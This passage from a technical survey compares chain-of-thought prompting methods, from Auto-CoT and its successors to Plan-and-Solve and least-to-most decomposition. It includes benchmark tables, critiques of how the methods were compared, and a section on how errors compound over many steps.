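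Mistakes also tend to cluster in certain kinds of question. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the problems into eight groups by similarity, zero-shot CoT failed on 52.3% of one group, compared with 21.3% of the whole set. Eight random examples would contain about 1.7 wrong solutions on average (8 × 0.213), while eight from the worst group would contain about 4.2 (8 × 0.523). Using similar questions as examples is therefore riskiest for the kinds of problem the model most often gets wrong.

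### The algorithm

Auto-CoT takes its examples from different groups. It needs a collection of questions from the task, but not their answers.

1. Convert each question into a vector, a list of numbers, with Sentence-BERT. This is a small language model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors.
2. Sort the vectors into k groups with k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each question to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its questions, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The number k is also the number of worked examples, which was eight for most datasets.
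3. In each group, take the question nearest the centre and have the model solve it with "Let's think step by step".
4. Keep the result if the question has at most 60 tokens and the solution at most five steps, which the program counts by line breaks. For arithmetic problems with a number as the answer, that number must also appear in the reasoning. If the result fails, try the next-nearest question.
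5. Put the k examples in front of every new question, and end the prompt with "Let's think step by step".

All questions in the task get the same examples. Building them takes at least k calls to the model, and more if the program rejects some solutions. After that, each question takes about as much compute as with manual CoT.

Questions near the centre of a group make better examples even when every solution is correct. In a test on MultiArith that used only correct solutions, GPT-3 scored 93.7% with the most central questions, 89.2% with random questions from each group, and 88.7% with those farthest from the centre.

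### How many of the examples are wrong

Zhang and colleagues overstate what the grouping achieves. They argue that if all the mistakes fell into one group, taking one question from each of eight groups would give a chance of more than 7/8 that all eight examples were correct. The chance would be 47.7%, because the seven examples from the other groups would certainly be correct and the one from the bad group would be correct 47.7% of the time. The 7/8 figure is the smallest share of examples that could be correct. The average share would be (7 + 0.477)/8, or about 93%.

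That would still be a large improvement. With eight random questions and an error rate of 21.3%, the chance that a prompt has no mistakes is only 0.787⁸, or about 15%.

In practice, the other groups contain mistakes too. Over three runs on MultiArith, the prompts averaged 1.3 wrong solutions among eight examples without the limits in step 4, and 0.3 with them. Random selection would give about 1.7, so the limits reduced the number of mistakes more than the grouping did. The grouping mainly keeps the remaining mistakes from all being of the same kind.

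The limits were less effective on other tasks. On GSM8K they reduced the average number of wrong examples from 3 to 1.7. On StrategyQA, 2.3 of the six examples were wrong with or without the limits, and on CommonsenseQA the number fell only from 3.3 to 2.7 out of seven.

One GSM8K example shows how a wrong solution can pass Auto-CoT's checks. Sloane counts 100 customers on the first day and 50 more than that on the second, and the three-day total is 500. How many came on the third day? The model correctly calculated 150 for the second day but answered 500 instead of 250. The example passed every check because the question is short, the solution has few steps, and 500 appears in the reasoning.

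### Results on ten datasets

The table shows GPT-3's accuracy in percent. AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP are sets of short arithmetic word problems.

| Dataset | Direct, no examples | Zero-shot CoT | Direct, with examples | Manual CoT | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 22.7 | 78.7 | 33.8 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.5 | 40.7 | 15.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| AddSub | 77.0 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
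| AQuA | 22.4 | 33.5 | 24.8 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| SingleEq | 78.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 | 63.7 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 64.6 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| StrategyQA | 54.3 | 54.8 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | 0.2 | 57.6 | 0.2 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Coin flips | 53.8 | 91.4 | 57.2 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Auto-CoT beat zero-shot CoT on all ten datasets, by 2 to 13 points. It also matched or beat manual CoT on all ten, but by only 1.1 points on average. On AQuA, the lead over manual CoT was two questions out of 254. On CommonsenseQA, examples with no reasoning did about 5 points better than Auto-CoT. Written steps were hurting performance on that task, and automating the examples did not fix this.

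The comparison with manual CoT also favours Auto-CoT because Wei and colleagues used the same hand-written examples for five of the six arithmetic datasets, while Auto-CoT built a new set for each. Some of Auto-CoT's lead may come from having examples that fit each dataset more closely, which a person could also write. Zhang and colleagues took the scores for the other four methods from the papers by Kojima, Wei and their colleagues rather than running those methods themselves.

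They tested Codex on three of the datasets, with these results in percent:

| Dataset | Zero-shot CoT | Manual CoT | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 64.8 | 96.8 | 93.2 |
| GSM8K | 31.8 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| AddSub | 65.6 | 84.6 | 91.9 |

With Codex, Auto-CoT scored 3.6 points lower than manual CoT on MultiArith, a difference of about 22 questions. Its lead on GSM8K depends on which published score is used for manual CoT. *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 63.1% for manual CoT with the same version of Codex, which would put Auto-CoT slightly behind.

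### Deliberate mistakes and questions that arrive over time

Zhang and colleagues tested how much wrong examples matter by varying their number on MultiArith. Auto-CoT's accuracy did not fall much even when half of its examples were wrong. Accuracy fell more when all the examples came from the same group as the new question, as expected under the copying explanation.

Auto-CoT normally needs a collection of questions to start, which a new service may not have. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version for questions that arrive in batches of 30. The model solves the first batch with zero-shot CoT, and the program stores the questions and solutions. For each later batch, the program builds examples from everything stored so far, then adds the new solutions.

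On MultiArith, this version roughly matched manual CoT from the second batch on, but the test covered only 20 batches of fairly easy problems. On a harder task, wrong solutions could build up in the store because nobody checks them.

### What the later methods change

Researchers soon proposed other ways to choose the questions or improve the solutions. The main ones differ in how much they need from people:

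| Method | Example questions | Solutions | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT | One typical question from each group | The model writes them | No |
| Active-Prompt | Those the model is least sure about | A person writes them | No, the person supplies them |
| Automate-CoT | The combination that works best in trials | The model writes them | Yes |
| ECHO | One typical question from each group | The model writes them, then revises them | No |
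| CDW-CoT | A different selection for each new question | The model writes them | Yes |
| Analogical prompting | The model invents them for each new question | The model writes them | No |

### Active-Prompt and Automate-CoT

Active-Prompt automates the choice of questions but leaves a person to write the solutions. Diao and colleagues point out that writing eight solutions takes little time or money, and they think the hard part is knowing which eight questions to pick.

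Their program has the model answer each of up to 1,000 questions ten times, and selects those with the most varied answers. The simplest measure is disagreement, the number of different answers divided by ten. Another is entropy,

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of responses that gave answer j. If a yes-or-no question gets five of each answer, the disagreement is 0.2 and the entropy is 0.69. If it gets nine of one and one of the other, the disagreement is still 0.2 but the entropy is only 0.33. Entropy is therefore better for tasks with few possible answers.

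With two versions of GPT-3.5, Active-Prompt raised average accuracy on eight datasets by 1.5 to 3 points over manual CoT. Part of that gain could come from having new examples for the task, but the choice of questions also matters. Codex averaged 79.4% when the examples used randomly chosen questions, and 80.9% to 81.6% when the same person wrote solutions to questions the model was uncertain about.

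The published comparison of Active-Prompt with Auto-CoT is misleading. On GSM8K, it lists Active-Prompt at 73.2% and Auto-CoT at 47.9%, both with GPT-3. The Active-Prompt score comes from taking the most common of 40 answers to each question, with examples that Codex helped choose. When GPT-3 was used to choose the questions for the examples and gave a single answer to each test question, Active-Prompt scored 48.4%. Selecting the examples can also take up to 10,000 calls to the model.

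Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023) proposed Automate-CoT in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*. It has the model solve questions whose answers are already known, then discards every solution that ends in a wrong answer. A solution can still reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, but this check is much stronger than a limit on length.

The program then learns which combination of the remaining 100 or so examples works best. Each place in the prompt starts with a probability for every candidate. The program draws several trial prompts, measures how well the model does with each, and adjusts the probabilities for place i using

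gᵢ = Σₖ (Lₖ − L̄) ∇ log pᵢ(tₖ) / (I − 1).

Here I is the number of trial prompts, and Lₖ is the loss with prompt k. The loss is high when the model gives the correct answers a low probability. L̄ is the average loss, and pᵢ(tₖ) is the probability of the example in position i of prompt k. The program moves the probabilities in the opposite direction to gᵢ, so an example becomes more likely if prompts containing it do better than average.

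Across eleven datasets, Automate-CoT averaged 70.6% with GPT-3, compared with 68.0% for manual CoT, and 76.9% with Codex, compared with 74.2%. It scored 1.4 to 3.8 points higher than Auto-CoT's published GPT-3 results on five of the six datasets they share, and 0.8 points lower on the sixth, last letters.

### ECHO and CDW-CoT

Examples from different groups may also set out their reasoning differently. Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, suggest this makes them harder for the model to follow. Their method, ECHO, starts much like Auto-CoT. It then takes one example at a time, has the model solve that question again with the other examples in the prompt, and replaces the old solution with the new one. After a few rounds, the solutions have a common style, and many open the same way.

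Jin and Lu ran every method on the same version of GPT-3.5, which makes their comparison fairer than the original one. Auto-CoT averaged 79.2% over the same ten datasets, below manual CoT at 80.9%. ECHO equalled manual CoT after one round and reached 82.0% after four rounds with a larger starting set. Jin and Lu found that four rounds worked best by comparing scores on these same datasets, so the 82.0% may be slightly too high.

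Manual CoT scored 74.8% with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, ahead of ECHO at 74.0% and Auto-CoT at 71.7%. Most of Auto-CoT's shortfall came from coin flips, where it scored 71.4% and manual CoT scored 97.0%. The hand-written examples showed how to count the flips and check whether the total was even. The generated ones showed how to follow the coin from person to person, which Mixtral did less reliably, so a model that writes its own examples may miss the easier method.

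ECHO also works less well when the questions have little in common. When Jin and Lu mixed GSM8K with StrategyQA and built one set of examples for both, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2% on GSM8K and from 59.7% to 58.0% on StrategyQA. A developer whose application receives several kinds of request should therefore separate them before building examples.

CDW-CoT goes further and builds a different prompt for each new question. Fang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *CDW-CoT*, use questions with known answers to learn which examples work best for each group. For a new question, the program mixes the groups' preferences, giving group i the weight

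wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T),

where dᵢ is the distance from the question to the group's centre. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the nearest group, while a large T treats the groups almost equally. Fang and colleagues used 0.3.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| Dataset | Zero-shot CoT | Manual CoT | Auto-CoT | CDW-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.5 | 56.8 | 69.6 | 72.2 |
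| StrategyQA | 66.7 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 67.4 |
| Last letters | 76.7 | 61.4 | 50.6 | 82.7 |
| Coin flips | 44.4 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| MultiArith | 90.0 | 85.2 | 68.8 | 95.2 |
| AQuA | 48.0 | 32.7 | 31.1 | 59.0 |

Auto-CoT did worse than zero-shot CoT on four of the six datasets, and on three with the older Llama 2 13B. The advantage it had over zero-shot CoT in 2022 evidently does not carry over to every model.

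CDW-CoT's own lead is less certain, because the methods do not seem to have been tested on the same questions. Fang and colleagues set aside about 15% of each dataset for testing, which left only 39 questions for AQuA. CDW-CoT's score of 58.97% is 23 correct answers out of 39. Auto-CoT's 31.10% matches no whole number out of 39, but it does match 79 of the full dataset's 254 questions.

Their comparison of three versions of CDW-CoT on Llama 2 13B is more useful. The full method averaged 66.2%. Using only the examples chosen for the nearest group gave 61.1%, hardly better than the 60.9% from one selection for the whole dataset. Most of the benefit came from mixing examples suited to several groups. The test sets are small, though, so a few questions could change the averages noticeably.

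### Analogical prompting

Auto-CoT and the other methods described so far need a collection of questions. Analogical prompting doesn't, because the model invents its own examples for each new question. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask the model to recall three to five relevant problems, solve them, and then solve the new one, all in a single response. For a question about the chance that both pilots get fish for dinner, GPT-3.5 first made up three problems about drawing coloured balls from a bag.

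GPT-3.5's scores, in percent, were:

| Task | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot CoT | Analogical prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| MATH | 33.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| Word sorting | 67.6 | 68.4 | 75.2 |
| Logical deduction | 35.2 | 36.4 | 41.6 |
| Order of events | 44.8 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

For competitive programming, the researchers also had the model write a short tutorial on the relevant algorithms before the examples. With this method, GPT-3.5 solved 15% of problems with its first program, up from 11% with few-shot CoT, and GPT-4 solved 19%, up from 17%.

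The method depends on the model being able to solve the problems it invents. Yasunaga and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect responses to mathematics problems. The invented examples were relevant and correctly solved in 35 of the correct responses and 28 of the incorrect ones. The model could therefore fail even with good examples, often because the new problem was harder. The model also has to write several extra solutions for every question, whereas Auto-CoT builds its examples once.

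### Similar or representative examples

Whether to use similar examples depends first on whether their solutions are correct. GPT-3 did better with similar examples than with random ones only when people had written the solutions.

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, separated the effect of similarity from that of correctness. They had GPT-3.5 invent three kinds of example for problems in MATH and checked 50 of each kind by hand. They then put the examples in a new prompt, once with GPT-3.5's answers and once with answers from the stronger GPT-4. All the figures are percentages:

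| Invented examples | Correct answers | Accuracy with GPT-3.5's answers | Accuracy with GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the new problem | 62 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Not applicable to the new problem | 72 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Random mathematics problems | 86 | 39.2 | 40.0 |

Relevant examples did best when GPT-4 wrote their answers but worst when GPT-3.5 did, probably because problems similar to a hard problem are also hard, so GPT-3.5 gets more of them wrong. On GSM8K, though, all three kinds of examples did about equally well with GPT-4's answers. On five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, relevant examples had the best average even with GPT-3.5's own answers.

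Strong models also need less help finding examples. On GSM8K, Yasunaga and colleagues compared examples the model wrote itself with similar ones from the training data, which had correct solutions. An early, weaker version of GPT-3 solved 9% of problems with its own examples and 11% with the training examples, while a later version solved 61% with its own and 57% with the training examples.

The choice of examples can matter even when their solutions are correct. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* describes tests on five models, including Qwen3-14B, with prompts of up to 128 examples and reasoning supplied by the datasets. For sorting bank customers' questions into categories, the most similar examples worked best. For geometry, number theory and detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than either the least similar examples or an unselected set. Two geometry problems can look alike but need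 different methods, so a similar example may mislead the model.

Similar examples are therefore a good choice when their solutions are known to be correct and similar wording usually means that the same method applies. Otherwise, a representative set is safer. A prompt can also combine the two. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a prompt with a fixed set of examples, chosen with k-means to represent the test questions, plus others similar to the current question. The computer can process the fixed examples once and reuse the result for every question.

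### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o is the newest model tested with Auto-CoT itself in these studies. Jin and Lu measured its accuracy on GSM8K as 90.9% with manual CoT, 91.9% with Auto-CoT, 92.4% with ECHO and 92.3% with zero-shot CoT. The difference between ECHO and zero-shot CoT is about one question.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea behind Auto-CoT, that a model can learn from its own solutions, but without the grouping. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, they had three models solve the GSM8K training questions with zero-shot CoT, then chose examples at random from the solutions with correct answers. The table compares results with eight of these examples, eight from the dataset, and none. For the dataset examples, it shows the best of four combinations of prompt and marking method.

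| Model | Zero-shot CoT | The model's own examples | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 86.1 | 85.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 | 91.5 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.4 | 82.0 | 79.8 |

All three models did better with their own examples than with those from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that human-written examples distract a model by making it adapt to an unfamiliar style and format. But the models' own examples were little better than the instruction alone, except that Llama 3.1 8B reached 84.4% with 16 of them. The test is more recent than the models, which date from 2024.

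Reasoning models may get more out of long prompts. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports that Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, while it wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens. The order of the examples mattered more as their number grew. Arranging them so that the subject changed gradually from one to the next raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on one mathematics task with 64 examples.

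If a trial shows that examples help, a person can check the few that Auto-CoT produces before using them, which removes the method's main weakness with little effort. Qin and colleagues tried something similar with problems the model invented at random. They checked a few solutions by hand and used the same set for every question, which worked better than inventing new examples each time and cost much less.

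## Planning first and splitting a problem into subtasks

Worked examples show a model how to solve similar questions, but the model still has to find the steps for each new one. Plan-first prompting asks the model to find those steps before it solves the problem. Asking GPT-3 for a plan raised its accuracy by a few percentage points, but later models gain little or nothing from this on mathematics problems. Solving each part of a problem in a separate call to the model produces larger gains on tasks where the parts are easy to identify.

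### One problem divided in three ways

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) uses a worked example in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The problem has two stages because the total depends on how many Anna has. The table shows three ways to divide it, with illustrative responses.

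| Arrangement | Call | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and solution in one response | 1 | The problem, with an instruction to plan and then solve | Plan: find Anna's apples, then add Elsa's. Solution: 5 + 2 = 7, and 5 + 7 = 12. |
| Subtasks in order, with answers fed forward | 1 | The problem, with an instruction to split it | How many apples does Anna have? How many do they have together? |
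| | 2 | The problem and the first question | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| | 3 | The problem, the first question with its answer, and the second question | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| Separate prompts or tools | 1 | The problem, with an instruction to split it | The same two questions |
| | 2 | Only "Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more. How many does Anna have?" | 7 |
| | Calculator | 5 + 7 | 12 |

When the model plans and solves in one response, it can use the whole problem and everything it has written so far. Solving the subtasks in order takes more calls, but a program can check each answer before passing it on. If each subtask has its own prompt, the model has only the information the program puts in that prompt. A developer can then send different subtasks to different models or tools, and run two at the same time if neither depends on the other's result. The two sums in the apples example can't run at the same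 time, because the second uses the 7 from the first.

The same method can take more than one of these forms. Zhou and colleagues used separate calls for least-to-most prompting on some tasks but a single response for GSM8K. Khot and colleagues proposed Decomposed Prompting in 2022. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as an interleaved method, meaning that the model chooses each subtask after seeing the result of the one before, rather than listing them all at the start.

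People can also divide the task themselves, as most of the developers on GitHub did when their prompts contained a list of steps. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed list saves the model from having to plan and makes the results less variable, but can't adapt to individual questions. A model that writes its own plan can adapt it to each question, but may leave out a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one.

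### Plan-and-Solve

Wang and colleagues designed Plan-and-Solve after examining GPT-3's mistakes with zero-shot CoT. GPT-3 got 46 of 100 GSM8K problems wrong. The researchers attributed 7 of these errors to faulty calculation, 12 to a missing step and 27 to misunderstanding the problem.

"Plan-and-Solve Prompting" introduces two prompts. The basic one, PS, is meant to keep the model from skipping steps. It asks for a plan and then continues, "Then, let's carry out the plan and solve the problem step by step".

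The longer prompt, PS+, also targets calculation errors. Before planning, the model has to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals". While carrying out the plan, it has to "calculate intermediate variables", paying attention to correct arithmetic and common sense, and then show the answer.

The table shows accuracy in percent for a later version of GPT-3 than the original Auto-CoT tests used. The researchers reported PS results only for arithmetic.

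| Dataset | Zero-shot CoT | PS | PS+ | Manual CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| AddSub | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| AQuA | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| SingleEq | 88.1 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| SVAMP | 69.9 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.2 | – | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| StrategyQA | 63.8 | – | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| Last letters | 64.8 | – | 75.2 | 70.6 |
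| Coin flips | 96.8 | – | 99.6 | 100.0 |

PS+ beat zero-shot CoT on all ten datasets, by 1.6 to 10.4 points. Manual CoT beat PS+ on six of the ten.

Average accuracy on the six arithmetic datasets rose from 70.4% with zero-shot CoT to 72.9% with PS, which adds an instruction to plan, and 76.7% with PS+, which adds further instructions. Planning therefore produced less than half of the gain, but the extra instructions did not work without it. With a prompt only to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, GPT-3's GSM8K score fell to 50.5%.

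The comparison also favours PS+ because Wang and colleagues tried several wordings of their prompt on each dataset but used only the usual sentence for zero-shot CoT. On AQuA, four wordings scored between 42.5% and 46.0%, and the highest appears in the main results. The GSM8K figure is also the best of three, and it beats zero-shot CoT by 38 problems out of 1,319.

### Which errors fell

The researchers then sorted the mistakes on the same 100 problems for all three prompts:

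| Prompt | Calculation | Missing step | Misunderstanding | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| PS | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| PS+ | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |

Missing-step errors fell most, while misunderstandings stayed the same, probably because a model that misreads a problem also plans for the wrong problem. These numbers are small, and the sample favors PS+, which led zero-shot CoT by 7 points here but by only 2.9 on the full dataset. GPT-3 also didn't always plan when instructed to. In a separate check of 100 responses to PS, 90 contained a plan.

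Voting over several responses helped much more than planning did. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, accuracy with PS+ rose from 58.7% to 73.7%. Zero-shot CoT reached 70.7% with the same voting, so the plan still added 3 points.

Asking reasoning models to plan first seems to bring no benefit. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested Plan-and-Solve on four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking on. On three sets of mathematics problems, neither accuracy nor response length differed noticeably from zero-shot CoT. The study counted a problem as solved if any of five responses was right, which could hide a small difference in how often a single response is right.

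### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou and colleagues developed least-to-most prompting for problems that are harder than the worked examples, where CoT prompting often fails. The name comes from educational psychology, where it describes a series of prompts that help a student learn a new skill. The method has two stages:

1. Splitting. The prompt contains examples of problems with their subproblems, followed by the new problem. The model lists the subproblems, and the original question goes at the end of the list.
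2. Solving. The prompt contains examples of solved subproblems, then the subproblems answered so far, then the next one. The program adds each answer to the prompt and continues until the model has answered the original question.

For the last-letter task, the model splits the list "think, machine, learning" into subtasks, starting with "think", then "think, machine", then the full list. After finding that "think, machine" gives "ke", it only needs to add the "g" from "learning" to get "keg". With CoT prompting, the model writes down all the last letters and joins them at the end.

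The researchers tested both methods on code-davinci-002, a version of Codex. Each prompt included two worked examples, one with a two-word list and one with a three-word list. The test set had 500 lists of each length, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

| Words in the list | Direct answering | CoT prompting | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
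| 8 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

Least-to-most prompts are longer, so Zhou and colleagues also gave CoT prompting more examples. With eight examples, CoT prompting's accuracy on 12-word lists rose only to 38.4%. Most least-to-most errors came from joining the letters. In one case the model had "dte", needed to add "w", and wrote "dte" again.

The difference was even larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In the hardest version, the test commands need longer action sequences than any in the training data.

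*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) describes how the method handles "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists four parts: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates "look right", the program adds that translation to the prompt for "look around right", and so on.

| Method | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
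|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| CoT prompting | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

The figures are percentages, and those for text-davinci-002 come from only 100 commands. Least-to-most prompting used 8 examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them. CoT prompting used the same 14 translation examples but had no splitting stage, so the gap between the two methods measures the effect of splitting. Earlier specialised systems needed more than 15,000 training examples to solve SCAN.

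### Why last letters and SCAN suit the method

In both tasks, the wording of the problem shows where to split it. A list can be split after each word, and SCAN commands follow a grammar of only 20 rules. Each subproblem slightly extends one the model has just solved, and the examples in the prompt cover every kind of extension the model will meet. A longer problem therefore needs more steps of the same kinds.

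School mathematics doesn't work this way, because finding the subproblems is a large part of solving the problem. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting improved code-davinci-002's accuracy by only 1.5 points. Zhou and colleagues used the apple problem as the only worked example and sorted the results by the number of steps in the reference solution:

| Steps needed | CoT prompting | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
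| 2 | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| 5 or more | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| All problems | 60.9 | 62.4 |

Splitting a problem into subtasks slightly lowered accuracy on problems the same length as the example and helped most on the longest ones. When a person supplied the split, the model could solve almost every problem it had failed.

Least-to-most prompting did better on DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting or arithmetic, where most problems are easy to split into subtasks. On the questions about American football, it scored 73.4%, while CoT prompting scored 59.6%, less than the 62.7% for direct answering with examples.

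Someone also has to write new examples of how to split a problem for each kind of task. Zhou and colleagues point out that an example that splits a word problem about apples doesn't teach a model how to split the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

### Where separate calls are worth the cost

Liu and colleagues compared direct answering, zero-shot CoT and Plan-and-Solve with three approaches that use several calls:

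- ReAct: the model alternates between deciding what to do next and doing it.
- Plan-and-execute: one call writes a list of subtasks, and later calls carry them out in order.
- Branching plan-and-execute: the plan also records which subtasks depend on which, so unrelated ones don't have to wait for each other.

All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model from 2024. The table compares the best approach for each benchmark with zero-shot CoT. Scores are averages over five runs, and token counts are averages per question.

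| Task | Best approach | Its score | CoT score | Its tokens | CoT tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Zero-shot CoT | 93.5 | 93.5 | 396 | 396 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Plan-and-execute | 52.1 | 50.1 | 10,521 | 890 |
| Code (HumanEval) | ReAct | 89.9 | 86.2 | 3,422 | 725 |
| Writing, 5 facts | Branching plan | 64.3 | 49.6 | 3,432 | 591 |
| Writing, 10 facts | Branching plan | 63.9 | 51.3 | 6,596 | 816 |
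| Comprehension (HotpotQA) | Branching plan | 65.2 | 63.2 | 6,600 | 1,467 |

Separate calls produce a large gain only on the writing task, in which the model must write a story containing the answers to 5 or 10 trivia questions. The score is the share of answers that appear, so it measures recall of unrelated facts more than writing. Giving each fact its own subtask is an obvious way to divide the work.

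Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated responses to ordinary writing requests out of 10. The branching plan averaged 8.5 and direct answering 8.3, but the branching plan used more than seven times as many tokens. The ratings covered only 50 questions across five kinds of task.

The other gains were small. Plan-and-execute scored 2 points higher than CoT prompting on MATH but used almost twelve times as many tokens. ReAct's lead in code is about five problems, because the published scores fit a set of 131 HumanEval problems instead of the full 164. In Claude's ratings, CoT prompting did better than ReAct on code. Plan-and-Solve scored slightly below zero-shot CoT on all six rows of the table, so planning within one response didn't help here.

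It makes more sense to use a compute-heavy approach only where it is needed, which is the idea behind Select-Then-Decompose, the method the paper is named after. The model reads the question and picks one of the six approaches. After solving the problem, it rates its confidence in the solution from 0 to 1 in response to another prompt. If the rating is below 0.7, the program tries another approach, starting with the group that uses the least compute.

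On MATH this scored 52.4%, about the same as plan-and-execute, and on HotpotQA it matched the branching plan, both times with a quarter of the tokens. About 85% of the final answers came from approaches that use a single call.

The contribution of the confidence check is less certain. The reported HumanEval score falls from 88.55% to 85.98% without it, but the first figure is consistent with solving 116 of 131 problems and the second with solving 141 of 164, so the two versions may not have been tested on the same problems.

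Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the planning and solving models, using three Qwen2.5 models on MATH. Using a larger model for the subtasks raised accuracy much more than using a larger one for the plan. However, the planner must follow the required format, which the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models often failed to do. If only one stage can use the stronger model, it should be the stage that solves the subtasks, which agrees with what Sprague and colleagues found about execution.

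### Subtasks the model already knows

A split can be logically correct and still lower accuracy. Tong and colleagues showed this in March 2026 with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They trained it to add six-digit numbers, then tested it on seven-digit ones with two different sets of written steps. This is how each set handles 1,234,561 + 1,323,212:

| Stage | Familiar steps | Unfamiliar steps |
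|---|---|---|
| Split | Separate the last digits, 1 and 2 | Separate the millions from the rest |
| First sum | 123,456 + 132,321 = 255,777, then × 10 = 2,557,770 | 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 |
| Second sum | 1 + 2 = 3 | 234,561 + 323,212 = 557,773 |
| Combine | 2,557,773 | 2,557,773 |

Compared with direct answering, the familiar steps raised accuracy substantially, but the unfamiliar ones lowered it, and it fell further as the researchers added more worked examples, up to five. This is consistent with their theoretical limit on a model's error, which rises when a step is unfamiliar.

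However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of subtask difficulty. The model received extra training on the steps of the familiar split and none on those of the other. The unfamiliar split isn't obviously harder either, because its only difficult sum has six digits, and the model had also practised six-digit sums. The model may have lacked practice with that way of laying out the work.

In either case, a developer can test each kind of subtask separately before building a prompt around it. If the model gets a subtask wrong in isolation, putting it in a longer chain won't help.

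### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is pⁿ. For a 100-step task with 99% accuracy per step, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

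If the error rate per step falls to a tenth, a chain can be about ten times as long with the same chance of success. A small improvement in the accuracy of each step can therefore matter more than a better plan.

The last-letter results show that p, here the success rate per word, can change with the length of the problem. CoT prompting's 84.2% accuracy on four words implies a rate of 95.8% per word, while its 31.8% on twelve words implies only 90.9%. For least-to-most prompting, the per-word rates are 98.5% and 97.5%. The shorter subproblems raised the model's success rate per word and kept it nearly steady.

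Real chains don't always follow the formula. A model sometimes corrects its own mistakes, and some mistakes don't affect the answer. Mistakes may also be related, as when one misreading causes errors in several steps.

### A million steps without an error

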